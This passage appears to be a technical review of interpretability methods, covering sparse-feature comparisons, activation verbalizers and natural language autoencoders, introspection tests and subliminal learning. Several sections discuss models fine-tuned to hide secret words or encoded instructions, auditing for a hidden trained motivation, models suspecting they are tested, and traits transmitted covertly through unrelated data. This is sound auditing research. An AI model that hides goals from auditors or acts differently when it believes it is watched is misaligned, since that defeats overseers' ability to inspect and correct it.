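| Fine-tuned on human and machine-written texts | 89.1% | 89.2% |

With the general-purpose dictionary, much of the useful evidence was in features without reliable labels, so a written comparison based only on the well-labelled features would have missed some of what distinguishes machine text from human text. Fine-tuning the dictionary on the relevant kind of text solved this problem. An evaluator could try fine-tuning the dictionary on models' answers before comparing them.

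People can also check the labels. In *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and reviewed the labels, and the researchers then rewrote the inaccurate ones and discarded features with no coherent meaning. For each word in a text, their dictionary combines 768 numbers from a separate embedding model with the probabilities that the two compared models gave the word. The researchers scaled up the probabilities so that the embedding would not outweigh them. The resulting features mark contexts in which one model predicts text better than the other, such as archaic spelling, where larger models did better. Unlike the Llama method, this one needs the compared models' probabilities as well as text.

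### Features from an untrained network

A label can pass such a test even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family and on copies with random weights. The random copies are a control because they can't contain concepts learned from text.

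A Llama model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones where the feature was really active. Labels for the random copies scored close to those for the trained models when the models were larger, but the trained version had a clearer advantage for the smallest models. A further control fed the network new random numbers for every occurrence of a word. Scores fell to near chance, so the test does reject labels for features with no consistent pattern.

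A consistent pattern can survive random weights. Normally a word enters the network as the same vector each time. Suppose an activation is a mixture of two directions, z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

W(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂) = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂).

Multiplying by the matrix changes the directions but not the strengths z₁ and z₂, so an SAE may still be able to separate the two components. A real network does more than multiply by one matrix. Heap and colleagues leave open which mechanism explains their results.

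The features themselves were quite different. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, while in the random copies they mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. One feature in a random copy was active on "Stark" in Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark, but its label described nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. The labelling model had filled in a meaning when the examples shared only a string of letters.

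Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. Labels from this dictionary predicted whether a feature was active in a passage with 87% accuracy, compared with 90% for an ordinary one. But the dictionary could still learn a good deal within this limit. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the random weights that determine where features are active, only about 30% of features had labels with accuracy above 70%.

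A label can therefore score highly because it predicts where a feature is active, even if the network computes nothing with the concept in the label. This is a serious problem if the aim is to explain the network, because someone might wrongly conclude from the "Stark" label that the random copy represents authority.

The objection matters less when the aim is to describe text, because the claim is about the answers, which people can check. If a feature is active in 30% of one model's answers and 12% of another's, that difference is real whether or not Llama uses the feature for anything. A wrong label can still misdescribe the difference. People can catch that mistake by reading the answers, but this check won't find a habit that the dictionary missed.

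If the random copies' single-word features described the answers as well as the trained reader's features do, counting words would be enough and a large reader would be unnecessary. Repeating the Grok-4 comparison with features from an untrained Llama would test this directly. In Jiang and colleagues' retrieval tests, sparse features generally did as well as keyword search or better, which suggests that the trained reader adds something.

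Their study of Tulu-3, a model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, shows how a description can be checked without the reader model. In a sample of Tulu-3's training data, features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with features for hope in the answers. The researchers looked at the texts and found that many answers to mathematics problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then gave Tulu-3 new problems, and it produced the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It also used the phrase for some programming problems, while Llama's own chat version never did. The researchers used the features to find this pattern, but anyone can confirm it by searching the answers for the phrase.

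## Putting a model's activations into words with a second model

A comparison based on sparse features can only find features that are in its dictionary. A verbalizer, a language model that describes another model's activations in words, isn't limited to a fixed list. Researchers hope its answers contain *privileged information*, meaning facts about the target model that its inputs and outputs alone don't reveal. But the verbalizer also has broad knowledge of the world, and a fluent answer looks the same whether it came from that knowledge or from the activations.

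### From an activation to a sentence

The target processes a text, and the researchers copy its activation at one or more tokens. They then run the verbalizer on a prompt that contains a placeholder and insert the copied activation at the placeholder's position. From there the verbalizer computes as usual and writes an answer.

*Patchscopes* puts a target model's activations into words without training either model. It gives the second model, the verbalizer, a prompt such as "The name of the city is" followed by a placeholder, and replaces the placeholder's activation with one from the target. This can work when the target and verbalizer are copies of one model, because the same numbers then mean roughly the same thing in both. If the models are different, researchers first have to fit a linear map from the target's activations to the verbalizer's.

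*LatentQA* trains the verbalizer on questions with known answers. For example, the researchers tell the target to talk like a pirate, and the verbalizer learns to answer questions about the assistant's tone from the activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Their verbalizers, called oracles, add the target's activation v to the placeholder's own activation h after scaling it to the same length:

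h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 20), v is rescaled to (0, 5) and the oracle continues with (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The result would be the same for v = (0, 2). The oracle therefore can't distinguish activations that differ only in length, which is a small limitation built into the method.

A *natural language autoencoder* needs no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They train two copies of the target together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z, and a *reconstructor* turns z back into an activation ĥ(z). The aim is to make the two activations as close as possible. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

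1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require the description to be true, or even to be in English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the texts behind the activations. During the main training, they penalised the verbalizer for departing from the style of those summaries. Claude Opus 4.5, a third model, therefore also influences the finished descriptions.

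### Answering from the text alone

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues tested whether verbalizers needed the activations at all on a benchmark used in earlier work. The benchmark has six kinds of question, such as what a country's currency is or which sport an athlete plays. The target and verbalizer were copies of one model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B. As a control, the researchers gave the same model the original text and the question but no activations.

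| Model | Text only | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral | 68% | 61% | 27% |

The scoring favoured Patchscopes, which produced one answer for every layer of the verbalizer and got credit if any of them was right. Patchscopes was also unstable, as its average for Llama rose from 38% to 49% when the researchers ran the same computations one after another instead of in parallel.

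Anyone with the text could have done as well on the benchmark, so these results don't show whether the verbalizers used or ignored information from the target model.

The activations also contain enough of the text to make this explanation realistic. Li and colleagues trained another Llama to rebuild the input from the target's activations at one layer. With the activations for every token, the reconstruction was nearly word for word. With only one token's activations, it kept the gist of the sentence but got the facts wrong. For example, it changed a team "moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" to one moving to the Toyota Center in 2007. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the full reconstructions. It got 82% of the currencies and 76% of the athletes' sports right, compared with 79% and 84% for LatentQA. A verbalizer could therefore answer most of this benchmark's questions by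 recovering the text and using its own knowledge.

### Facts that only one model has learned

Telling which of the two models an answer came from requires facts that only one of them has. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, gave each a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport, and fine-tuned the target on about 36,000 biographies and interviews. They then gave the target only "My name is" and a person's name, and asked the verbalizer for that person's attributes.

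There were three versions of these people. In the plausible version, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, names and attributes are both made up. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table shows how often each method named the right country, with Llama as both target and verbalizer.

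| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 72% came mostly from the verbalizer guessing from names rather than reading the target's memory. When Li and colleagues had it read the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers fitted the original, plausible facts better than the ones this target had learned. Without this test, the 72% would have looked like a success. Answers filled in this way are especially convincing because they are what a reader would expect.

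Accuracy on the fantasy version was zero for all six attributes, but this result is harder to interpret. To answer correctly, the verbalizer would have had to write "Zephyrball", a word it had never seen. The target may also not have recalled much about a person from the name alone. In a follow-up with 200 fantasy people and at most ten possible values per attribute, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the verbalizer on 160 of the people and tested it on the other 40. LatentQA scored 15 to 33%, depending on the attribute. A linear probe fitted directly to the target's activations did little better, at 18 to 38%, and random guessing among ten values would give 10%.

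Li and colleagues conclude that a verbalizer may need to share the target's knowledge. But their verbalizer had not learned about the 40 people in the test, so it had probably gained the vocabulary rather than the knowledge. The probe's low scores also suggest that these activations didn't contain much to read.

The reverse experiment gives clearer evidence. Only the verbalizer had learned about the people, so LatentQA's accuracy should have been zero. Instead, it ranged from 12% for countries to 45% for foods, the figure mentioned at the start. Guessing from a short list could explain the result for countries, but is unlikely to explain the one for foods. The verbalizer had identified the names from the activations and answered with what it had learned about those people.

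### Hidden words and fine-tuned traits

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on secrets it had words for. They used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about one word, such as "gold" or "moon", without saying it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma, and the text given to the copies did not mention the word. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. Neither the text nor the oracle's general knowledge reveals which word a particular copy is hiding, so this result is good evidence of privileged information.

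The advantage was smaller for copies of Llama 3.3 70B that secretly follow encoded instructions, where the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier internal method scored 52%. In this task, the prompt does contain the secret, but in encoded form. Much simpler methods that need no access to activations could also compete, such as having the model continue a user message beginning "The secret is". The oracles equalled or beat these methods on two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

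For models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice, the researchers gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompt. Subtracting the activations removes much of what comes from the prompt. An auditing agent that used the oracle's descriptions scored an average of 2 out of 5, enough to identify the subject of the fine-tuning. An existing method that used the same differences did equally well, but needed tuning for each task.

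Karvonen and colleagues also built a version of the invented-people test, with real foods and sports assigned at random. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training, and it reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The target models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about these people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so their knowledge was fragile and the activations may not have contained it reliably.

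Verbalizers can therefore report some things that only the target has learned, despite the zeros in the fantasy test. But the oracle names the secret word only 21% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little evidence.

### Reading several model families

All the oracles described above read activations from copies of the model they were built from. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral model to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 20% on the six kinds of question, while a Llama verbalizer scored between 41 and 84%. When asked which country paella comes from, the Ministral verbalizer answered Japan. It did better on material like its training data, where it could at least identify a target's creative style. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better training might have solved the problem.

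*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (May 2026) suggests that a second model, the verbalizer, can put a different target model's activations into words. A trainable *adapter* converts one activation from the target into a series of inputs that the verbalizer can process like words. The adapter first learns to help the verbalizer rebuild the target's input text. Then the adapter and verbalizer learn together to answer questions about that text. Each layer of each target needs its own adapter, but several targets can share a verbalizer.

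The table compares readings of Llama 3.1 8B. The score uses a language model's embeddings to measure how close the answers are in meaning to reference answers. Higher scores are better, and scores can be negative.

| Method | Verbalizer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Llama 8B | 0.379 |
| Adapter | Qwen3 4B | 0.369 |
| LatentQA | Llama 8B | 0.370 |
| Activation oracle | Llama 8B | 0.362 |
| Patchscopes | Llama 8B | −0.147 |

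A smaller model from another family, Qwen, did about as well as Llama's own verbalizers. It scored between 0.354 and 0.377 on two Gemma models and a Yi model. Ministral's failure was therefore in the translation.

All the questions, however, were about details of the text that the target had just processed, such as a person's profession. Good answers show that the verbalizer can recover the text's content from the activations, but not that it can report what the target believes about the text or has learned elsewhere.

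Some of the score also comes from the verbalizer alone. When the researchers removed the adapter's output, the fine-tuned verbalizer still did fairly well on classification questions, presumably because it had learned which answers were common. It did much worse on specific facts and summaries, which it could get only from the activation. The score also depends on the verbalizer's size. With the same Llama activations, it rose from 0.323 with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen verbalizer to 0.388 with a 14-billion-parameter one. If a laboratory read two targets with verbalizers of different sizes, it could easily mistake the effect of verbalizer size for a difference between the targets.

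### False claims in the descriptions

Natural language autoencoders describe a single activation in several sentences, and most of the checkable claims in them seem to be wrong. Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The descriptions correctly identified a planned rhyme with "rabbit", but one also quoted a phrase, about wearing a white jacket, that was not in the text.

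In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common such claims are in four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A DeepSeek model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the text. Depending on the autoencoder, the text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims. For example, one text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names.

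The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the preceding text neither stated nor implied it, so a description could be marked down for correctly saying what the model was about to write. The figures therefore measure how well the descriptions agree with the text, not how often they are wrong about the model's reasoning.

The same descriptions also contained a lot of useful information. A judge that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report something similar for their Claude autoencoders, whose descriptions usually get the theme right and the specifics wrong. If a text is about a historical dynasty, the description might name a king of that dynasty who isn't in the text. By Anthropic's count for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were right, 28% of claims about particular people or things,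 and 24% of claims about details.

Further training does not seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no decline. Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders of their own and found that unsupported claims and badly written sentences became more common as reconstruction improved. An index combining these two problems had correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 with reconstruction. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so these correlations don't show that training for reconstruction causes the errors. They do rule out using a better reconstruction score as a sign of more truthful descriptions.

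### Why a false description can reconstruct an activation

The reconstructor can recover activations from false descriptions if the verbalizer uses those descriptions as a consistent code. Suppose half of all activations are (1, 0) and come from recipes, while the other half are (0, 1) and come from contracts. The verbalizer writes "This text is about dogs" for every recipe and "This text is about ships" for every contract. The reconstructor learns to map the description about dogs to (1, 0) and the one about ships to (0, 1). Every description is false, but the reconstruction is perfect and the fraction of variance explained is 1.

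Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, came close to producing such a code. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B in the usual way and another that started from statements that Claude had deliberately made false.

| Starting statements | Variance explained at the start | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
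|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's honest summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Claude's false statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two ended with nearly the same reconstruction score, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. No one could have told from the score alone which one made more.

The false descriptions still carried some information, because they usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Most of the reconstruction quality seems to come from that word, and once a description identifies it, the rest can apparently be almost anything without making the reconstruction much worse. An autoencoder that started from only the paragraphs about the end of the text reached 0.67.

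Training does remove text that carries no information. Zhang and Turner also added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting summary, and it disappeared within 100 training steps. Descriptions are limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that changes with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training can leave it in place.

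*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the problem as a difference between picking out a state and saying what it does. For example, a description might read "active on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". The first half may already be enough for the reconstructor to build the right activation. If so, the second half could be true, false or missing without changing the score.

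Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find some connection between truth and reconstruction. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that one would expect this if the reconstructor responds to how near a claim's wording lies to the right activation. True claims about a text are usually near, but so are well-chosen false ones. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the test gives no evidence about claims about the model's reasoning.

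The score can also fail to reward a true and informative claim. Lek and colleagues prove this for activations scaled to length 1. If the reconstructor returns the vector u, also of length 1, its squared error on an activation h is

‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2 h · u.

The average error over all the activations that fit a description is 2 − 2 μ · u, where μ is their mean. The best u points in the direction of μ and leaves an error of 2 − 2‖μ‖, so only the mean matters. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Then the mean is zero and the error is 2. The true description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the mean of the remaining two, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), is still zero, so the error is still 2.

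Flow-NLA instead adds noise to the activation and scores the description by how much it helps to remove the noise. The word "horizontal" now improves the score because it rules out vertical candidates that the noisy activation might otherwise suggest. Across three models, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78–84% to 61–73%, still a majority, while the descriptions were similarly useful. The new score still doesn't measure whether the claims are true.

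Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead rewarded truth directly. For the last 50 training steps, a language model judge rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Auditors mostly want to know about the model, but the judge could only check claims against the text.

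### Testing a description on the target

Claims about a model's reasoning need a test that doesn't depend on the verbalizer. Šekrst and Geld take their standard for such a test from earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers found an internal feature for Texas while the model was working out the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

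In a similar test on the couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to Opus's activation changed the rhyme about half the time. This supports the claim that the activation influenced the rhyme, but it doesn't show that the other sentences in the description are accurate.

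One of the method's most prominent uses is to find out whether a model suspects that it is being tested, but none of these checks settles that question. Anthropic reports finding such suspicion in the descriptions for 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and less than 1% of real conversations. The comparison is a sensible control, because a verbalizer that mentioned tests regardless of the activations would do so in both settings. But the verbalizer is itself a copy of Claude, so if the activations reveal that a scenario looks contrived, it may add the conclusion that the scenario is a test and present this as the target's thought. Such additions would also be more common on test problems, so the comparison does not rule them out. Šekrst and Geld make the related point that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would pass the same checks as a belief about being tested.

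The descriptions are more reliable as leads to investigate. In one exercise, an automated auditor tried to discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data responsible, it succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Those examples confirm the explanation even if the descriptions were wrong in other respects.

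Bazzani and Mossing also found a task on which Qwen3 8B did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The model had to judge an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book, and the descriptions helped with almost every wording of the question. Claude Opus 4.8 could identify languages and periods much more accurately from the text, so the text did contain the information. The result shows that the descriptions contained something Qwen could not report when asked. Part of the gain could still come from the verbalizer's extra training, and fine-tuning Qwen to judge the texts directly would be a useful control.

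Scores on all of these tests improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving.

### Blind spots that come from training

Training a verbalizer on a fine-tuned model's activations, an obvious remedy when it misses something about that model, can make it miss more. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found this in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to hide one of five words and trained a separate verbalizer, called an activation oracle, on each copy. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on copies hiding other words and 35% for oracles trained on copies hiding the same word.

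The 94% is much higher than the 21% in the earlier secret-word test, partly because the oracle here read activations from the copy's own replies, which often contained hints. The comparison between oracles is still fair, since they all read the same activations.

Bersia and Gaintseva could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to say it, and they traced the failure to the later layers, where the oracle forms its answer. The oracle probably learned to disregard the word because it was in the background of every training example but was never the answer to a question. Every oracle did worse on copies trained to refuse all questions about their secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller. But an oracle trained on its own target was not reliably better in any setting. When such an oracle reports nothing unusual, an auditor should check with one that was not trained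 on the suspect model.

### How confident to be in an answer

An oracle that is only sometimes right would be more useful if we could tell which of its answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested five ways of measuring confidence on the secret-word task, using four oracles that were right 17 to 65% of the time. A confidence score is well *calibrated* if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

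The oracle's stated confidence was useless for judging whether its answer was correct. The largest Qwen oracle stated 100% confidence both when it correctly named "blue" and when it got the same word wrong, and on average its stated confidence was higher for wrong answers. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better, giving 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one. If the auditor could list the possible words in advance, scoring each one directly worked better still and more than doubled accuracy in some cases. This only helps if the true answer is on the list, because the method can only return one of the listed words.

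Accuracy also depended heavily on the layer. The largest Qwen oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the target model, but only 6% of the time with activations from the middle.

Agreement between repeated answers measures the oracle's consistency. It tracked accuracy here because general knowledge offers no clue to the secret word. But a verbalizer can be just as consistent when it fills in an answer from its own general knowledge. One that infers Pakistan from the name Mohammad Aziz would probably say so 20 times out of 20, even when reading a target that had learned he was French. To find out whether agreement indicates accuracy for a given kind of question, an auditor would need test cases like the shuffled people, where what the target learned contradicts what the verbalizer would guess.

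## What a reader sharing the target's weights can pick up

Most of the verbalizers above started as copies of the model they described, partly because a copy can use the target's activations without translation. A copy might also contain information about the target that an outsider can't work out, a kind of advantage philosophers call *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you feel directly but other people have to infer from your face, your words or a measurement.

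The *privileged access hypothesis* predicts that a language model trained to explain its own computations will explain them more accurately than other models trained on the same task. Barez and colleagues list it among the core hypotheses of research on models' internals. Researchers have tested it by comparing explanations from copies of the target model with explanations from other models. Separate research on hidden traits that pass between models through unrelated data also shows how much a shared starting point matters.

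### Training models to explain themselves

The most direct test is by Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a different team from the one behind the invented biographies. They used existing interpretability methods to answer three kinds of question about a target, then fine-tuned *explainer* models to give the same answers:

- **Feature descriptions:** what kind of input activates a given direction in the target's activations? The answer might be "city names".
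- **Activation patching:** if an activation from "Rome is the capital of" replaces the matching one in "Paris is the capital of", does the target's answer change, and to what?
- **Input ablation:** if a hint such as "Hint: B" disappears from a multiple-choice question, does the target's answer change, and to what?

The target for feature descriptions was Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained all the explainers on sparse-autoencoder features, then tested them on new features and on whole activations, which were not in the training data. A language model scored the feature descriptions against reference labels. For whole activations, the score is the correlation between the activity predicted from a description and the real activity, multiplied by 100.

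| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (same model as the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random initial translation | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

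A copy of the target beat a much larger Llama on both tests. On whole activations, the larger Llama and Qwen did worse than simply reusing the label of the most similar training feature.

However, models that don't share the target's weights score lower partly because they have to translate its activations. The 70-billion-parameter model does this with a linear map from the target's activations to its own. When the researchers fitted this map before the main training, the model's score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. Qwen's map started from random numbers, so Qwen's score may understate what it could learn about the target.

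Llama 3 8B did just as well as the target's own copy, so the table also doesn't show that a model has to be the target to explain it well. Li and colleagues found that explainers generally did better the more their activations resembled the target's. This supports the idea that similarity to the target helps, with being the same model as the extreme case.

The copy also needed much less training data than Qwen. With 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the full set, it reached 71% of its final score on new features and 89% on whole activations. Qwen reached 35% and 46% of its final scores, which were lower than the copy's. Good labels are expensive, so needing fewer of them is useful whatever the reason.

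For the other two kinds of question, the target was Qwen3 8B, and the explainers were Llama 3.1 8B and a copy of Qwen. The copy predicted the full outcome of activation patching 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama. For input ablation, the figures were 83% and 58%. Qwen without the training scored 5% and 9%, so models don't have this ability by default.

On input ablation, both explainers read only text, so translation can't explain the gap. But the Qwen copy could use what *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls *self-simulation*, in which a model works out what it would answer and then reports on that answer. The copy could answer the question as if the hint were missing, while Llama had to guess what Qwen would say. This gives the copy a real advantage, but doesn't require it to understand how Qwen reaches its answers.

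### Predicting behaviour from explanations

These explainers needed special training. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations that models ordinarily give. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would say about a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

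gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations produced higher gains in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The GPT-5 models had the largest advantage, scoring 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. Even for them, the other models' explanations were almost 90% as useful, presumably because any competent model would name the same risk factors.

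Models that reason before answering could also have drawn on reasoning that outsiders never saw. The Gemma models, which don't reason this way, had the smallest advantage (1.7 points), though still clearly above zero. Because every substitute came from a different family, this test can't separate self-knowledge from family resemblance either.

### Tests that found no privileged access

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models have privileged access to their own probabilities. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, compared the probabilities a model gave the two sentences, and asked the model directly which one was acceptable. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained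 from different random starting weights.

Across 21 open models, the more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. These models had not been trained to describe themselves, so the result doesn't rule out that training could produce privileged access.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, questioned an earlier report that a model could tell whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. They found that models nearly always answered "high" after writing a deliberately crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models' temperatures. They compared the original claim to saying that a person who reads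 a thermometer and reports a fever is introspecting.

This is good evidence against that claim but weak evidence about privileged access in general, because nobody did better than chance, including the outsiders. The temperature setting also takes effect only after the network has computed its probabilities, so the model's activations contain no direct record of it.

Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. Self-simulation would probably fail this standard, because an outsider with access to Qwen can run it without the hint.

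The broadest test so far also found no advantage in sharing the target's weights. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of such edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other. For both targets, the other model predicted the effects as well as the target itself did.

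They also gave an outside predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, descriptions of the target's activations from activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse features, but none of these made its predictions better than reading the conversation alone. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

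Shared weights therefore seem to help a reader decode activations and guess the target's answers. There is much less evidence that they help the reader explain why the target behaves as it does. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly interprets the earlier self-prediction experiments as showing that a model can use its own learned concepts, but not necessarily that it is aware of its own processing.

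### A preference hidden in numbers

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect and published it in *Nature* in 2026. In their main experiment, a *teacher* model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that could refer to owls, then used the remaining sequences to fine-tune a *student* with the same base model. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than it had before fine-tuning.

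Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, describe how the original team searched the data for the trait by asking other language models to examine it and by putting examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. Neither method worked. In another control, the team shuffled the numbers across the teacher's answers, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their order, and the effect became much weaker. So the signal was not just a few telltale numbers, such as a code for owls.

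The team also proved that a sufficiently small training step on a teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. A simplified version shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change δ, and a matrix J converts small changes in weights into changes in output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by Jδ. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, one step of size η changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

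δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which can't be negative.

Suppose a toy model has two weights, a and b. The numbers it outputs depend on a + 2b, and a alone controls its preference for owls. Raising a by 1 in the teacher raises the number output by 1. One training step of size 0.1 toward that output raises the student's a by 0.1 and b by 0.2, so its preference for owls grows slightly although it was trained only on numbers. If another model's numbers depended on −a + 2b, a step toward the same rise would lower a by 0.1 and weaken its preference for owls.

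### Students from other base models

The original team found little transfer between different base models, and some later experiments had the same result. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions. A student from the same Qwen model became better at counting letters by training on these answers. A Nemotron student trained on the same answers scored 9.5% on letter counting, almost the same as a control student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers (9.3%).

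Other experiments found weak transfer between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. Qwen students trained on them named cats in 57 to 80% of their answers about preferences, depending on the training settings. Llama students named cats in a few percent of their answers, up from 0 of 1,000 before training.

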